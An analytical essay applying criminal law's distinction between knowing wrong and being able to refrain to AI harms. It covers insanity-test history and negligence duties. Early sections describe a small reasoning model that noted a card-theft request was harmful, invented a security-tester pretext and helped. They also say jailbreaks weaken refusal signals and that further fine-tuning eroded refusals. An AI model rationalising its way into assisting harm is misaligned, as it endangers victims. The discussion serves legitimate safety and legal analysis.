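# Knowing and refraining: whether the two capacities of criminal law help assign responsibility for AI harms

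## What it means for a system to detect harm and not refuse

Criminal law distinguishes two capacities. Cognitive capacity is the ability to know what one is doing and that it is wrong. Volitional capacity, or control, is the ability to refrain from an act one knows to be wrong. A person can have one without the other, and courts and legislatures have disagreed since the nineteenth century about whether someone who knew but could not refrain deserves punishment.

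Large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, can show a similar split when part of the service classifies a request as harmful but the service helps with it anyway. If harm follows, courts and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible: the company that trained the model, a company that altered it, the company that offered it to the public, or several of them together. Criminal law's distinction between knowing and refraining can help them sort the facts, but it is less clear whether it can help them divide responsibility.

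### One request through a chat service

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) asked a small reasoning model (one that writes out its reasoning before it answers) for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop. The model should have refused, but it supplied detailed techniques.

A model turns a request into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes its reply from them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one signal in these numbers for whether a request is harmful and a separate signal for refusal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harm signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation across five model families. Zhao, Huang and colleagues add in a summary of their paper that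 a model may also refuse a request it internally classifies as harmless. Harm recognition here means only that a model classifies a request or act as harmful, internally or in words, whether or not the model has any awareness.

The next place to look is the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. In the credit card example, the model wrote in this text that the request was a problem. It then wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request mentioned one, and went on to help.

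Developers train models to refuse some requests at the answering stage, but they do not aim for a refusal whenever a dangerous subject comes up. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still allowing factual, historical and preventive questions about violence.

Outside the model, the service may run a classifier, a separate program that scores messages for risk. OpenAI offers one free to businesses that build applications on its models. According to its guide, *Moderation*, the classifier returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm. A plan for stealing card details would probably fall under "illicit", which covers advice on how to commit illicit acts.

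The flag does not stop the model, which "still generates normally", and OpenAI tells its customers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. If an application streams the answer, displaying it as the model writes, the scores arrive only after the answer is complete, when the user may already have read the whole plan. A business that wants an earlier warning can send the user's message to the classifier separately, before the model runs.

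A score measures the classifier's confidence that content belongs in a category, which is some distance from knowledge that anyone is in danger. In the guide's own example, a single frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence. Even a refusal can set off a flag if it discusses the harmful subject. Accuracy is uneven too. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists results on a measure where 1 means that the classifier ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. The classifier reached 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.673 for instructions on self-harm. (The measure also depends on how common each category is in the test data, so the comparison is rough.)

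A company's rules determine what happens after its system flags possible harm. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the ChatGPT user or blocks the response, and it bans the account in a very limited set of circumstances. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports a different approach for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, so the user is not refused but gets a weaker model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete the most dangerous of them.

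The company's staff are last in line. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read flagged conversations in context and can dismiss the flag, escalate the case or ban the user. The company notifies the police when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that, in its child-safety work, experts review material only when a classifier flags potential abuse. Under such an arrangement, an exchange that the classifier misses reaches nobody who could act on it, unless someone reports it. A flag can also lead to no effective action. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises a lawsuit in which a dead teenager's parents allege that this happened with 377 flagged messages.

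At each of these points, a system can detect harm and still not stop, and different parties control each point. The developer trains the model, a modifier trains it further, and the deployer offers it to users.

| Point in the service | Detection | Stopping | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | A harm signal | A refusal signal strong enough to shape the answer | Developer, modifier |
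| Chain of thought | A sentence that names the harm | Reasoning that ends in a decision to refuse | Developer, modifier |
| Answer | A warning in the text | A refusal | Developer, modifier, and the deployer through its standing instructions to the model |
| Classifier | A flag or score | None without a further rule | The classifier's supplier, and the deployer who chooses to run it |
| Company rule | A threshold that a score must pass | A block, warning, ban or transfer to a weaker model | Deployer |
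| Staff | A person who reads the exchange | A ban or a call to the police | Deployer |

One company may fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. (OpenAI's guides use "developers" for businesses that build applications on its models, but those businesses are deployers as defined above.) In the credit card example, the roles were separate. The model, s1.1-7B, began as a version of Qwen2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. That version refused nearly all such requests. Other researchers, with no harmful aim, trained it further on about a thousand science problems and puzzles, and it became far more compliant. A company that offered the altered model to the public could still have blocked the plan with a classifier.

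### Having a capacity and using it

An excuse admits that an act was wrong but denies that the actor is to blame, whereas a justification, such as self-defence, denies that the act was wrong. The philosopher David Brink argues in *Responsibility, Incompetence, and Psychopathy* (2013) that responsibility requires both cognitive and volitional capacity, so a serious impairment of either can be an excuse. His examples of impaired control include some cases of addiction, fears that a person can neither conquer nor work around, and damage to the prefrontal cortex. Unlike Brink's account, the English M'Naghten insanity test of 1843 concerns only knowledge, though some other insanity tests also excuse people who could not refrain.

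For Brink, responsibility depends on whether the person had the capacity, even if they failed to use it. A weak-willed thief who knows that theft is wrong and could have walked away has no excuse. If failing to use a capacity were an excuse, every wrongdoer would have one, because acting wrongly is itself such a failure. One bad act is therefore poor evidence of incapacity, so Brink considers how a person would behave across a range of situations. He suggests that a responsible agent regularly recognises sufficient reasons and acts on them, a standard he deliberately leaves vague.

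Likewise, one harmful answer does not show that a model was unable to refuse. Its behaviour over many similar requests is better evidence, and experimenters can gather this far more easily from a model than from a defendant because they can repeat the request with small changes as often as they like. But Brink's theory is about agents who can step back from their desires and evaluate them. A harm signal among a model's internal numbers is much less than that, so calling it "knowledge" uses the word in a weaker sense than Brink's.

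### When knowledge creates a duty

Civil courts, which decide whether one party must compensate another, use knowledge and control differently. A claim for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care, requires a duty of care. Knowing about a danger and having the power to prevent it can help create that duty.

A Rhode Island case shows how much this differs from the logic of excuse. In July 1994 James Gallagher, a 34-year-old who had suffered from delusions for years, killed a neighbour with a shotgun he kept in his mother's house. He eventually dropped an insanity defence and pleaded no contest to second-degree murder. The victim's family sued Gallagher's mother, who denied knowing about any guns. The jury disbelieved her and found her negligent, but the trial judge ordered a new trial because her son had no history of violence. The state's Supreme Court reversed that order over a dissent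 in *Raymond Volpe et al. v. James Andrew Gallagher et al.* (2003), with Justice Flanders writing for the majority.

The court adopted a rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law. The rule applies to people who let someone else use their property and are present at the time. They must take reasonable care to control that person if they know or have reason to know that they can, and if they know or should know that there is a need and an opportunity to do so. Under this rule, the mother's own knowledge and control together put her under an obligation. Her testimony that she would have got rid of any gun she found helped prove her control. Flanders wrote that the jury might well have decided otherwise if her son had threatened or dominated her.

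The son's illness might have excused him if he had kept his insanity defence and won. But it counted against his mother, because she knew about his delusions and so had a stronger reason to keep guns away from him.

Courts keep this kind of duty narrow. Flanders had to distinguish a Massachusetts decision, *Andrade v. Baptiste*, where the judges held that a wife had no legal ability to control her husband's misuse of his own guns, and so no duty. Under the general American rule, which Justice Kruger restated in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn those it endangers unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. In *Brown*, athletes whose coach had sexually abused them sued two sports bodies. The California Court of Appeal accepted in its 2019 decision that the United States Olympic Committee could have required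 the sport's governing body to adopt protective policies, but found no duty because the Committee had no direct control over coaches. The California Supreme Court affirmed the Committee's dismissal from the case.

No special relationship is necessary when the defendant's own conduct created the danger. *Bell v. Grow With Me Childcare & Preschool* (2018), a Nebraska case, describes a general duty of reasonable care for anyone whose conduct has created a risk of physical harm. An AI company's duty may therefore depend largely on how a court describes its role. If its model supplies the means of injuring someone, a claimant can argue that the company created the risk. If a user merely tells a chatbot about an attack he plans to carry out by other means, the company looks more like a bystander, and the claimant may have to show a relationship that gave it power over the user. A developer whose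 model others have altered and deployed is more like the Olympic Committee, because its influence is indirect.

Strict liability does not depend on fault, so it makes most of this inquiry unnecessary. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, among other things. The neighbour's family did not invoke it, and Flanders stressed that the Restatement rule on controlling others does not impose it.

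The finding "it knew but did not stop" can thus support opposite conclusions. It is a reason to blame an actor that could have stopped, but it may be a reason to excuse one that lacked control. If the actor was a company with power over the model, the finding may establish that the company had a duty and neglected it. People make errors when they apply the conclusion from one of these cases to another. Suppose it were proved that s1.1-7B registered the credit card request as harmful and that its further training had left it unable to refuse. This would be a reason to excuse the model, if anyone proposed to punish it. It would not excuse a company that deployed the model, and if the company had known of the defect, the same proof would count against it.

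Not every signal inside a model counts as something the company knew, because no employee reads the internal numbers behind each conversation. A flag in a log is closer to corporate knowledge, and a conversation open on a reviewer's screen is closer still. Negligence also covers what a defendant should have known, so an unread flag may matter if a careful company would have read it.

### Three questions for each case

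When an AI system has detected a harm and gone ahead, three questions keep these issues apart.

1. Who or what knew? The answer may be a representation inside the model, a sentence in its chain of thought, a classifier's score or a person who read the exchange. Only the last is knowledge in the ordinary legal sense, though the others may bear on what a company should have known.

2. Who could have stopped it? Timing matters here as well as power. A score that arrives after the answer cannot prevent that answer, but it may give the deployer a chance to prevent the next one.

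3. Does the answer change who should answer for the harm? In negligence it often will. Under strict liability it may change nothing. And where developer, modifier and deployer all knew and all could have acted, the two capacities do not by themselves fix each one's share.

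## How criminal law came to ask about knowledge and control separately

Criminal law developed its treatment of the two capacities mostly through the insanity defence. English judges settled on a test of knowledge in 1843. American courts then added a test of control, at first in a few states and by the late 1970s in nearly every federal circuit. Congress and several states removed it in the 1980s. German law and the treaty behind the International Criminal Court still treat loss of control as a full excuse, while England allows it only as a partial defence to murder.

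An imaginary defendant, Webb, shows what difference each change made. Every psychiatrist who examines him agrees that he has a serious mental disorder. He kills his neighbour, knowing that he is killing a man and that this is both a crime and morally wrong. He says that the disorder left him unable to stop himself, and the court believes him.

### M'Naghten and the test of knowledge

Early English tests excused only people who were almost totally mad. In 1724 a judge told a jury that a madman escaped punishment only if he understood his act no better than an infant or a wild beast would. Later juries were more lenient. James Hadfield shot at George III in 1800 because he believed he had to die to save the world but must not kill himself. He understood that the act was wrong and hoped to be executed for it, but the jury acquitted him. At the trial of Edward Oxford, who had shot at Queen Victoria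 in 1840, Lord Denman said that a man was not responsible if "some controlling disease" was the real power behind his act and he could not resist it. Somerville cited both trials in *Parsons v. State*, an Alabama decision of 1887, to support excusing people who cannot control themselves. English courts had therefore considered control before the M'Naghten test left it out.

Daniel M'Naghten was a wood-turner from Glasgow who believed that the governing Tory party was persecuting him and wanted him dead. In January 1843 he shot Prime Minister Robert Peel's private secretary in London, mistaking him for Peel. *Agency and Insanity* (Garvey, 2018) recounts that the prosecution had no medical evidence to counter the defence's, and that the presiding judge all but directed the jury to acquit. The Queen was displeased, since Edward Oxford had also been acquitted on the ground of insanity. The House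 of Lords then put five questions about insanity to the fifteen judges of the common law courts.

Their answer became the M'Naghten test. The accused must have been "labouring under such a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" that he was unaware either of the "nature and quality" of his act or of its being wrong. The first part covers a man who cuts a throat believing that he is slicing a loaf of bread. If a man kills because he thinks God has commanded it, he knows what he is doing, so his defence depends on what "wrong" means. English courts take it to mean legally wrong. In *R v Windle* (1952), a man who had given his wife a fatal overdose of aspirin told the police, "I suppose they will hang me for this", and his defence failed because the remark showed that he knew the act was illegal. Some American courts have taken "wrong" to mean morally wrong, which helps a defendant who knows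 the law but believes that he has a higher duty.

Webb would be guilty of murder under either meaning, because he knew everything that the test covers. Some legal writers think M'Naghten would have been convicted under the test, since he planned the shooting and probably knew it was illegal. Garvey treats M'Naghten's case as a check on any theory of insanity, and thinks a test is flawed if it would count him as sane.

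The wording has also changed. The judges of 1843 were concerned with what the accused actually knew, but Garvey points out that modern versions usually concern what he was capable of knowing. The change is from using a capacity for knowledge to merely having it. The modern wording is stricter, because a mentally ill defendant who could have realised that his act was a crime, but did not, has a defence only under the old wording.

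### Parsons and irresistible impulse

Nancy Parsons and her daughter stood trial in Alabama for shooting Nancy's husband, Bennett. There was evidence that Nancy believed he had used supernatural powers to make her ill and would use them to kill her. There was also evidence that the daughter had a severe intellectual disability. The trial judge followed the state's earlier decisions, which were based on M'Naghten, and the jury convicted both women of murder. The Alabama Supreme Court reversed the convictions in July 1887, with the chief justice dissenting in part.

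Somerville, who wrote the majority opinion, held that responsibility for a crime has two elements, "capacity of intellectual discrimination" and "freedom of will". He argued that whether a disease can destroy the will and leave the intellect working was a question of fact, like the existence of yellow fever. A judge who told jurors that only ignorance of right and wrong could excuse was in effect giving medical evidence. He had plenty of medical opinion to rely on. In 1864, fifty-four asylum doctors meeting in London had resolved unanimously that people who are undoubtedly insane can very often tell right from wrong. The superintendent of Alabama's own asylum reported that nearly every patient he met could be made to see their duties to others, at least faintly.

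This evidence shows that knowledge can survive serious mental illness. It is weaker proof that control can disappear, because an asylum can keep order through rules only if its patients are able to follow them.

Under the new Alabama rule, a jury first had to decide whether the defendant had a disease of the mind, and then whether he knew that the particular act was wrong. If he did know, he could still be acquitted if the disease had destroyed his "free agency", so that he had lost the power to choose between right and wrong and to avoid the act, and if the crime was "solely" the product of the disease. Anger, revenge and "wicked propensities" were no defence.

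Webb would be acquitted in Alabama if his disorder was the only cause of the killing. If he had also acted out of anger over an old quarrel with the neighbour, he would probably be convicted.

Before Somerville, courts in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa had already excused defendants whose illness left them unable to resist, and a Texas court had applied the same reasoning to kleptomania. Lawyers came to call this defence the "irresistible impulse" test, although Somerville's questions for the jury do not mention an impulse. In 1929 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. adopted a version that does, requiring that the defendant's illness "deprive him of the will power to resist the insane impulse". Some courts used the policeman-at-the-elbow test, considering whether the accused would have done the act with an officer standing beside them.

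The word "impulse" matters if Webb thought about the killing for weeks. It suggests something sudden, and a jury might decide that a man who planned carefully had not acted on an impulse. In its 1953 report, a British Royal Commission on capital punishment described people with melancholia who come to believe that only misery awaits their families and that death would be kinder. They may prepare the killing coolly, but the commission still considered it "the act of a madman". Under Somerville's own wording, planning does not by itself rule out the defence.

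### Durham and the product of mental disease

The Washington court went further in 1954, in the case of Monte Durham, who had broken into a house in July 1951, two months after a psychiatric hospital discharged him for the third time. A psychiatrist testified repeatedly that Durham was of unsound mind at the time of the break-in, with hallucinations and delusions of persecution. When asked whether Durham knew right from wrong, the psychiatrist said that Durham could give the right answer if asked, but that he couldn't tell how far the symptoms had influenced Durham's behaviour. The trial judge treated the testimony as no evidence about Durham's state of mind and convicted him.

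In *Durham v. United States*, Bazelon (1954) reversed the conviction and replaced both tests then in use. He objected mainly to any rule that makes responsibility depend on a single symptom, whether ignorance or a sudden urge. He quoted an earlier opinion of the same court that mocked the idea of "a separate little man in the top of one's head" called reason, who guides another little man called impulse. Under Bazelon's rule, which resembled one New Hampshire had followed since 1870, a defendant was not responsible if his act was "the product of mental disease or mental defect".

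Under the Durham rule, knowledge and control were no longer separate legal requirements. Jurors could hear evidence about both, but they did not have to find that either had failed. If Webb introduced some evidence of his disorder, the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt either that he had no disorder or that it did not cause the killing. Webb would be acquitted. The rule would also acquit a man who could stop but whose delusions had supplied the motive, so in this respect it was wider than any control test.

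The rule gave great influence to psychiatrists, who could largely decide a case by calling a condition a disease and the crime its product. In 1962 the court responded with a legal definition of mental disease that made control relevant again. The definition required an abnormal condition that "substantially affects mental or emotional processes" and also substantially affects "behavior controls".

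### The Model Penal Code and Brawner

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, had meanwhile drafted the Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislation. Under section 4.01, a defendant is not responsible if, because of mental disease or defect, he "lacks substantial capacity" to do one of two things. He must be able "to appreciate the criminality [wrongfulness] of his conduct", and he must also be able "to conform his conduct to the requirements of law". (The brackets are the drafters' own and give legislatures a choice of word.)

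This test was easier for defendants to meet than M'Naghten or Parsons. "Substantial" allows for degrees, so a defendant need not have lost a capacity completely. "Appreciate" requires more than being able to recite that killing is wrong. The control half does not mention impulse, so a defendant who planned his crime can still rely on it.

In *United States v. Brawner* (1972), the D.C. Circuit gave up the Durham rule and adopted section 4.01, but kept its own 1962 definition of mental disease. Bazelon, by then chief judge, called the change "largely an anticlimax" in his separate opinion, because the important differences between the two approaches had vanished years before. *The Brawner Rule* (1973), a law review article, describes it as "a change in name only". The 1962 definition helps to explain these reactions, since Washington juries had already been considering behavioural control for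 ten years.

In California the change was larger. Ronald Drew, a 22-year-old former mental patient, accused another bar customer of stealing five dollars from him, then hit a police officer who was trying to take him outside. Two court-appointed psychiatrists testified that he had not understood that the assault was wrong. The prosecution called no witnesses on the point, but the jury found him sane under M'Naghten. Tobriner (1978), in *People v. Drew*, ordered a new trial on Drew's sanity under the Model Penal Code test. One of his reasons was that M'Naghten distorts testimony. A psychiatrist who thinks a defendant could not control himself may say instead that he could not tell right from wrong, because only then will the jury hear about the illness.

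Tobriner also pointed to earlier California defendants for whom the old test made little sense. One was a boy with schizophrenia who understood that killing his mother would be murder, but whose emotional state left him unable to stop himself. Webb is in almost the same position. He would be acquitted under section 4.01, and more easily than under Parsons, because he would not have to show that his disorder had destroyed all control or was the only cause of the killing. By 1978, all but one of the federal circuits and fifteen states had adopted the section 4.01 test.

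### The American retreat

California kept the new test for less than four years. On 8 June 1982 its voters approved Proposition 8, a long criminal justice measure that redefined insanity and dropped the control half of the test. The defendant had to prove that he was incapable of understanding the nature and quality of his act "and of distinguishing right from wrong". Supporters and opponents did not mention insanity in their arguments in the official voters' pamphlet.

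Thirteen days later, a jury in Washington found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity of shooting President Ronald Reagan and three other people. The jurors had applied the Model Penal Code test from *Brawner*, and the prosecution had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Hinckley was sane. After a public outcry, many states that had adopted the Code's test returned to some form of M'Naghten. The California vote came before the verdict, so the verdict cannot have caused the whole retreat, though it is often treated as the cause.

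Proposition 8 removed the control test and, read literally, its "and" also required a defendant to meet both of M'Naghten's conditions, which had been alternatives. Jesse Skinner had strangled his wife while on a day pass from a psychiatric hospital. He believed that the marriage vow "till death do us part" gave him a God-given right to kill a partner who broke it. The trial judge found that Skinner knew he was killing her but did not know that it was wrong, and therefore ruled him sane. In *People v. Skinner*, Grodin (1985) rejected this reading, concluding that the voters had meant to restore the old test, with "or" between its two conditions, and that a literal "and" would have returned the law to the wild beast test. The correction does not help Webb, because he meets neither condition.

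The federal courts began their own retreat from the control test in April 1984. Robert Lyons had become addicted to narcotics that doctors prescribed for several painful illnesses, and prosecutors charged him with obtaining more by fraud. He offered evidence that the addiction had damaged his brain and left him unable to obey the law. Gee (1984), writing in *United States v. Lyons* for the federal appeals court that covers Texas and Louisiana, held that addiction alone is not a mental disease. He then removed the control half of the court's insanity test, although neither side had asked him to, mainly because psychiatrists had no reliable way to measure self-control. The court would in future treat all criminal impulses as resistible, "including those not resisted". Rubin (1984), dissenting, objected that punishing people for what they could not avoid is punishment without fault. Lyons received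 a new trial, at which he could use evidence of brain damage only to show that he had not appreciated that his conduct was wrong.

Congress extended this result to all federal courts on 12 October 1984 with the Insanity Defense Reform Act. To be excused for insanity, a federal defendant must now have been "unable to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts" as a result of a "severe" mental disease or defect. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity—Present Statutory Test* explains that Congress added "severe" to exclude conditions such as an immature personality or a pattern of antisocial tendencies. A federal court would convict Webb, however severe his disorder. He could still use psychiatric evidence to deny that he had a specific intention the crime requires, but this would not help him because he meant to kill.

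Kansas went further in 1995, when it abolished the M'Naghten defence. A defendant can use mental illness only to show that he "lacked the culpable mental state required as an element of the offense charged". A defendant who did not understand what a gun does may not have intended to kill, but one who knew that he was killing someone and believed that God had ordained it has no defence. James Kahler, who had shot four members of his family, argued that the Constitution entitled him to a test of right and wrong. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of six that it did not. The Court had already refused in 1952 to make states adopt an irresistible impulse test, so the Constitution does not require states to excuse defendants who lack control or those who cannot tell right from wrong. Four other states had rules like that of Kansas.

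(Kagan uses "cognitive capacity" only for understanding what one is doing, and "moral capacity" for understanding that it is wrong. In the wider sense used here, cognitive capacity includes both.)

Webb would be convicted in Kansas, but at sentencing he could present evidence that he was unable to obey the law, and the judge could send him to a mental health facility instead of a prison. Kahler could also argue that his illness reduced his blame, but the jury sentenced him to death.

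It is uncertain how much these changes of wording affect ordinary verdicts. Garvey cites a study by Henry Steadman and colleagues which found that California's return to M'Naghten did not affect the use of the insanity defence. He also cites an experiment by James Ogloff in which the choice of test had little influence on jurors' decisions. Perhaps jurors rely mainly on their own sense of who is insane. But the wording can decide a case, especially when a judge sits without a jury. Skinner's judge said he would have found Skinner insane under the Model Penal Code test, but found him sane only because of one conjunction.

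### Where control remains part of the law

Section 20 of the German Criminal Code fully excuses a person if a mental disorder made him unable to recognise that his act was wrong or unable to act on that recognition. The disorder must be a pathological mental disorder, a profound disturbance of consciousness, an intellectual disability or another serious mental disorder. An older German provision, which Somerville quoted with approval in 1887, was less exact and referred to a disturbance that excluded "the free determination of his will". In the present wording, control is the ability to act on what one knows, which Webb says he lacked. He would be acquitted, though the court could order him into a psychiatric hospital if he remained dangerous.

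German courts can also reach an intermediate result. If Webb's disorder had greatly reduced his control without removing it, he would still be guilty, but section 21 would allow a lighter sentence. Under the Model Penal Code, the same finding could lead to a complete acquittal.

The Rome Statute of 1998, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets a higher threshold. Article 31(1)(a) excludes responsibility if a mental disease or defect "destroys" a person's capacity to appreciate the unlawfulness or nature of his conduct, or his capacity to control it in line with the law. The court tries only international crimes, so suppose Webb was a soldier and his victim a prisoner of war. He would have a full defence if his capacity for control was destroyed, but not if it was only badly impaired.

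England has never added control to its insanity test. A bill introduced in the House of Commons in 1874 would have done so, and the Lord Chief Justice supported its central idea, but it did not become law. In the Homicide Act 1957, Parliament instead created the defence of diminished responsibility, which applies only to murder and reduces the offence to manslaughter.

The leading case is *R v Byrne* (1960). Byrne had strangled a young woman and mutilated her body, and there was evidence that he found his violent sexual desires difficult or impossible to control. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, held that an "abnormality of mind", the phrase in the 1957 Act, could include an inability to use willpower to control one's acts. The Court of Criminal Appeal replaced Byrne's murder conviction with one for manslaughter but left his life sentence in place.

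The Coroners and Justice Act 2009, whose changes took effect in October 2010, made the reference to control explicit. The defendant must have had an abnormality of mental functioning that arose from a recognised medical condition and substantially impaired his ability to understand his conduct, to form a rational judgment or "to exercise self-control". The abnormality must also help to explain the killing, but it need only be a significant contributory factor, whereas Parsons required the disease to be the sole cause.

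In England, then, Webb would be guilty of manslaughter. If he had burned down his neighbour's empty house instead, with the same disorder and inability to stop, he would have no defence, because diminished responsibility does not apply to arson and the insanity test does not cover control.

### Sanity presumed and disorder required

All these tests are exceptions to a presumption that the accused is sane. The M'Naghten judges made the presumption part of the instruction to jurors, and later courts kept it, so a prosecutor does not have to begin each trial by proving that the defendant could understand the law and obey it. Once the defendant offers evidence of insanity, the burden of proof depends on the jurisdiction and the period. Under the Durham rule, the prosecution then had to prove sanity beyond a reasonable doubt. In Alabama, Somerville required the defendant to show that insanity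 was more likely than not, which is also the rule in England and California. Oregon once required defendants to prove insanity beyond a reasonable doubt. Since 1984, federal defendants have had to prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a standard between Somerville's and Oregon's.

Such rules may matter as much as the definition of insanity, particularly for control, where the evidence is rarely clear. A court unsure whether Webb could stop would have acquitted him in Washington in 1972 and convicted him in Alabama in 1887.

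Every test also requires a mental disorder. If Webb had been healthy and merely furious, his claim that he could not stop would not amount to insanity anywhere. Gee quoted an earlier decision that an addict is not excused "simply because he wanted to very, very badly". Courts treat what counts as a disorder as a legal question, not a medical one. English judges have classed epilepsy and violent sleepwalking as diseases of the mind, although few doctors would call a person with either condition insane. A language model has no disease of the mind in any of these senses, so none of the tests, as they stand, could excuse it. Courts also have no settled presumption about whether a model that gave a harmful answer could have refused.

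Under the Model Penal Code, a defendant cannot prove a mental disorder by repeated crimes alone. The Code's definition of mental disease excludes "an abnormality manifested only by repeated criminal or otherwise anti-social conduct", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Insanity—Prior Law*. The *Brawner* court added that past crimes could be evidence of mental disease only if an expert testified that they pointed to an underlying illness. Repeated bad conduct is the easiest evidence to gather about an AI model, but it would not have been enough on its own to prove a human defendant's disorder.

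## The case against the control test and the replies to it

In every version of Webb's trial, the court believed him when he said he could not stop himself. Critics of the control test doubt that any court could have good grounds for that belief. Some also think the test is unnecessary, because anyone who truly loses control must have something wrong with his reasoning too. Older critics, many of them judges, feared that the test would leave the public unprotected. Few have argued that it is fair to punish a person who could not have refrained. The law professor Richard Bonnie argued in the American Bar Association's journal in 1983 for returning to a test of knowledge alone, but he accepted that someone who "cannot help" what he did is not blameworthy.

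### Telling "could not" from "did not"

Suppose a second man, Cole, has the same disorder as Webb and also kills a neighbour. Cole could have held back with effort but gave in, yet both men tell the court that they could not stop. In 1982, after the Hinckley verdict, the American Psychiatric Association doubted that experts could tell two such men apart. It wrote that the line between an irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted was "probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". It also reported that many psychiatrists thought their evidence about a defendant's understanding was more reliable than their evidence about his control. Bonnie added that the risk of invented defences and "moral mistakes" was greatest when experts and jurors had to speculate about self-control. The American Medical Association claimed that doctors could not diagnose this kind of insanity at all.

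In *Challenges to "A Most Dangerous Doctrine" or a "Fantastic Theory" of Volitional Insanity*, Bastani and Gavaghan (2016) reply that the law in New Zealand, where the insanity defence covers only failures of knowledge, is inconsistent. Courts there decide what a defendant understood by ordinary inference from his behaviour, his history and the medical evidence. Opponents of a control test, however, insist on scientific proof of what was happening in his mind, which nobody requires for knowledge.

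They support this with cases. Antonie Dixon, who killed one person and badly injured others in 2003, said that a severe personality disorder had kept him from knowing that his acts were wrong. The trial judge told the jurors that the defence required a brain "totally incapable" of understanding right and wrong. The Court of Appeal held that this was a mistake, because jurors should not assess the workings of a brain. They only had to decide whether Dixon probably did not know that what he was doing was morally wrong. Paul Warren killed two people while driving at more than 100 kilometres an hour, believing that he was in a time machine and could pass through walls. The judge accepted that Warren had not understood what he was doing, based on his medical history, his erratic behaviour beforehand and the opinions of two psychiatrists who examined him after the crash.

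Juries infer intentions in the same way. Two striking British miners who dropped concrete from a bridge onto a taxi and killed the driver said they had only meant to block the road. The jurors had to work out what the men intended from what they had done.

These cases are a good answer to anyone who demands certainty about control, but they do not show that control leaves as much evidence as knowledge does. In a South Australian case that Bastani and Gavaghan also describe, Charlie Adam said that bipolar disorder, heat and panic had left him unable to see that lighting a signal fire in the bush was wrong. The judge rejected this because Adam had taken precautions before he lit it, and so must have recognised the danger. Those precautions were evidence of what Adam knew, but it is harder to say what conduct would show that a person could not stop.

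One possibility comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who distinguishes two ways of dealing with a desire. A person can conquer it by resisting, or circumvent it by making it difficult to act on, as an alcoholic does when he throws out his liquor and avoids his old drinking companions. If Webb had begged a hospital to admit him the week before the killing and moved out of his street to get away from the neighbour, a court would have evidence beyond his word. If Cole had done nothing similar, the court would have a reason to treat him differently. Such evidence can be stronger or weaker, and many defendants will have none.

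Stephen Morse, a law professor and forensic psychologist who has opposed control tests for decades, argues that the evidence about control is weaker than the evidence about cognition. In *Criminal Responsibility Reconsidered*, a review of a book by David Brink, Morse (2023) says that there are many valid tests of cognitive capacities but no valid tests of control that avoid assuming the answer. He describes one published test whose central items included the clinician's own judgement of whether the subject could control himself, so the resulting study could only restate clinicians' judgements about who lacked self-control.

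### What clinicians and neuroscientists can measure

The psychologist Richard Rogers reviewed the research in 1987 and found nothing to support the Psychiatric Association's view that the cognitive half of the test had a stronger scientific basis. Bastani and Gavaghan report that he found psychiatrists more confident about their decisions on control than about those on knowledge, and no significant difference in how often the two halves of the test led to a recommendation of insanity. This undermines the claim that psychiatrists find control the harder question. But two psychiatrists can examine Webb separately, reach opposite conclusions and both be confident. Settling the matter would require knowing how often independent examiners of the same defendant agree about control, compared with how often they agree about knowledge. Rogers' findings on confidence and frequency do not show this.

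Neuroscience might offer an alternative to clinical opinion. Penney (2012), in *Impulse control and criminal responsibility*, observes that almost all legal systems excuse people who cannot appreciate that an act is wrong, because they assume punishment is justified only if the defendant could choose whether to do wrong. Lawyers disagree about whether the same reasoning covers people who understood but could not resist, and Penney looks to neuroscience for lessons on that question. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky wrote in 2004 that damage to volitional control can be as clear-cut as damage to any other brain function.

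The classic example of such damage is Phineas Gage, a nineteenth-century railway worker in Vermont who survived an explosion that drove an iron bar through his skull. People who had credited him with an "iron will" found that he now had great difficulty doing what he himself thought he should do. A case like Gage's is good evidence that injury can weaken control, but it doesn't show how weak control must be before a person is unable to refrain, or whether a particular defendant could have refrained on a particular day.

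Attempts to build a general measure have had little success. The psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control is like a muscle that tires with use, which would explain why constant temptation wears people down. Morse cites later research that found the model invalid. He also points out that most addicts stop without professional help and that the price of drugs affects how much they use. He says a change in an addict's brain does not prove that the addict cannot stop, since every experience changes the brain.

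Lawmakers are less sceptical about assessing self-control when they want to detain someone. In 2010 the New Zealand Law Commission rejected a control test because it doubted whether courts could apply it robustly. Four years later Parliament passed an act that lets the High Court order the detention of people who are likely to commit serious sexual or violent offences. The evidence may include a person's "limited self-regulatory capacity", and Bastani and Gavaghan treat this use of it as a second inconsistency. Similarly, Morse explains that under *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), a US state that wants to keep some sexual offenders in a secure hospital after their sentences must prove that they lack control.

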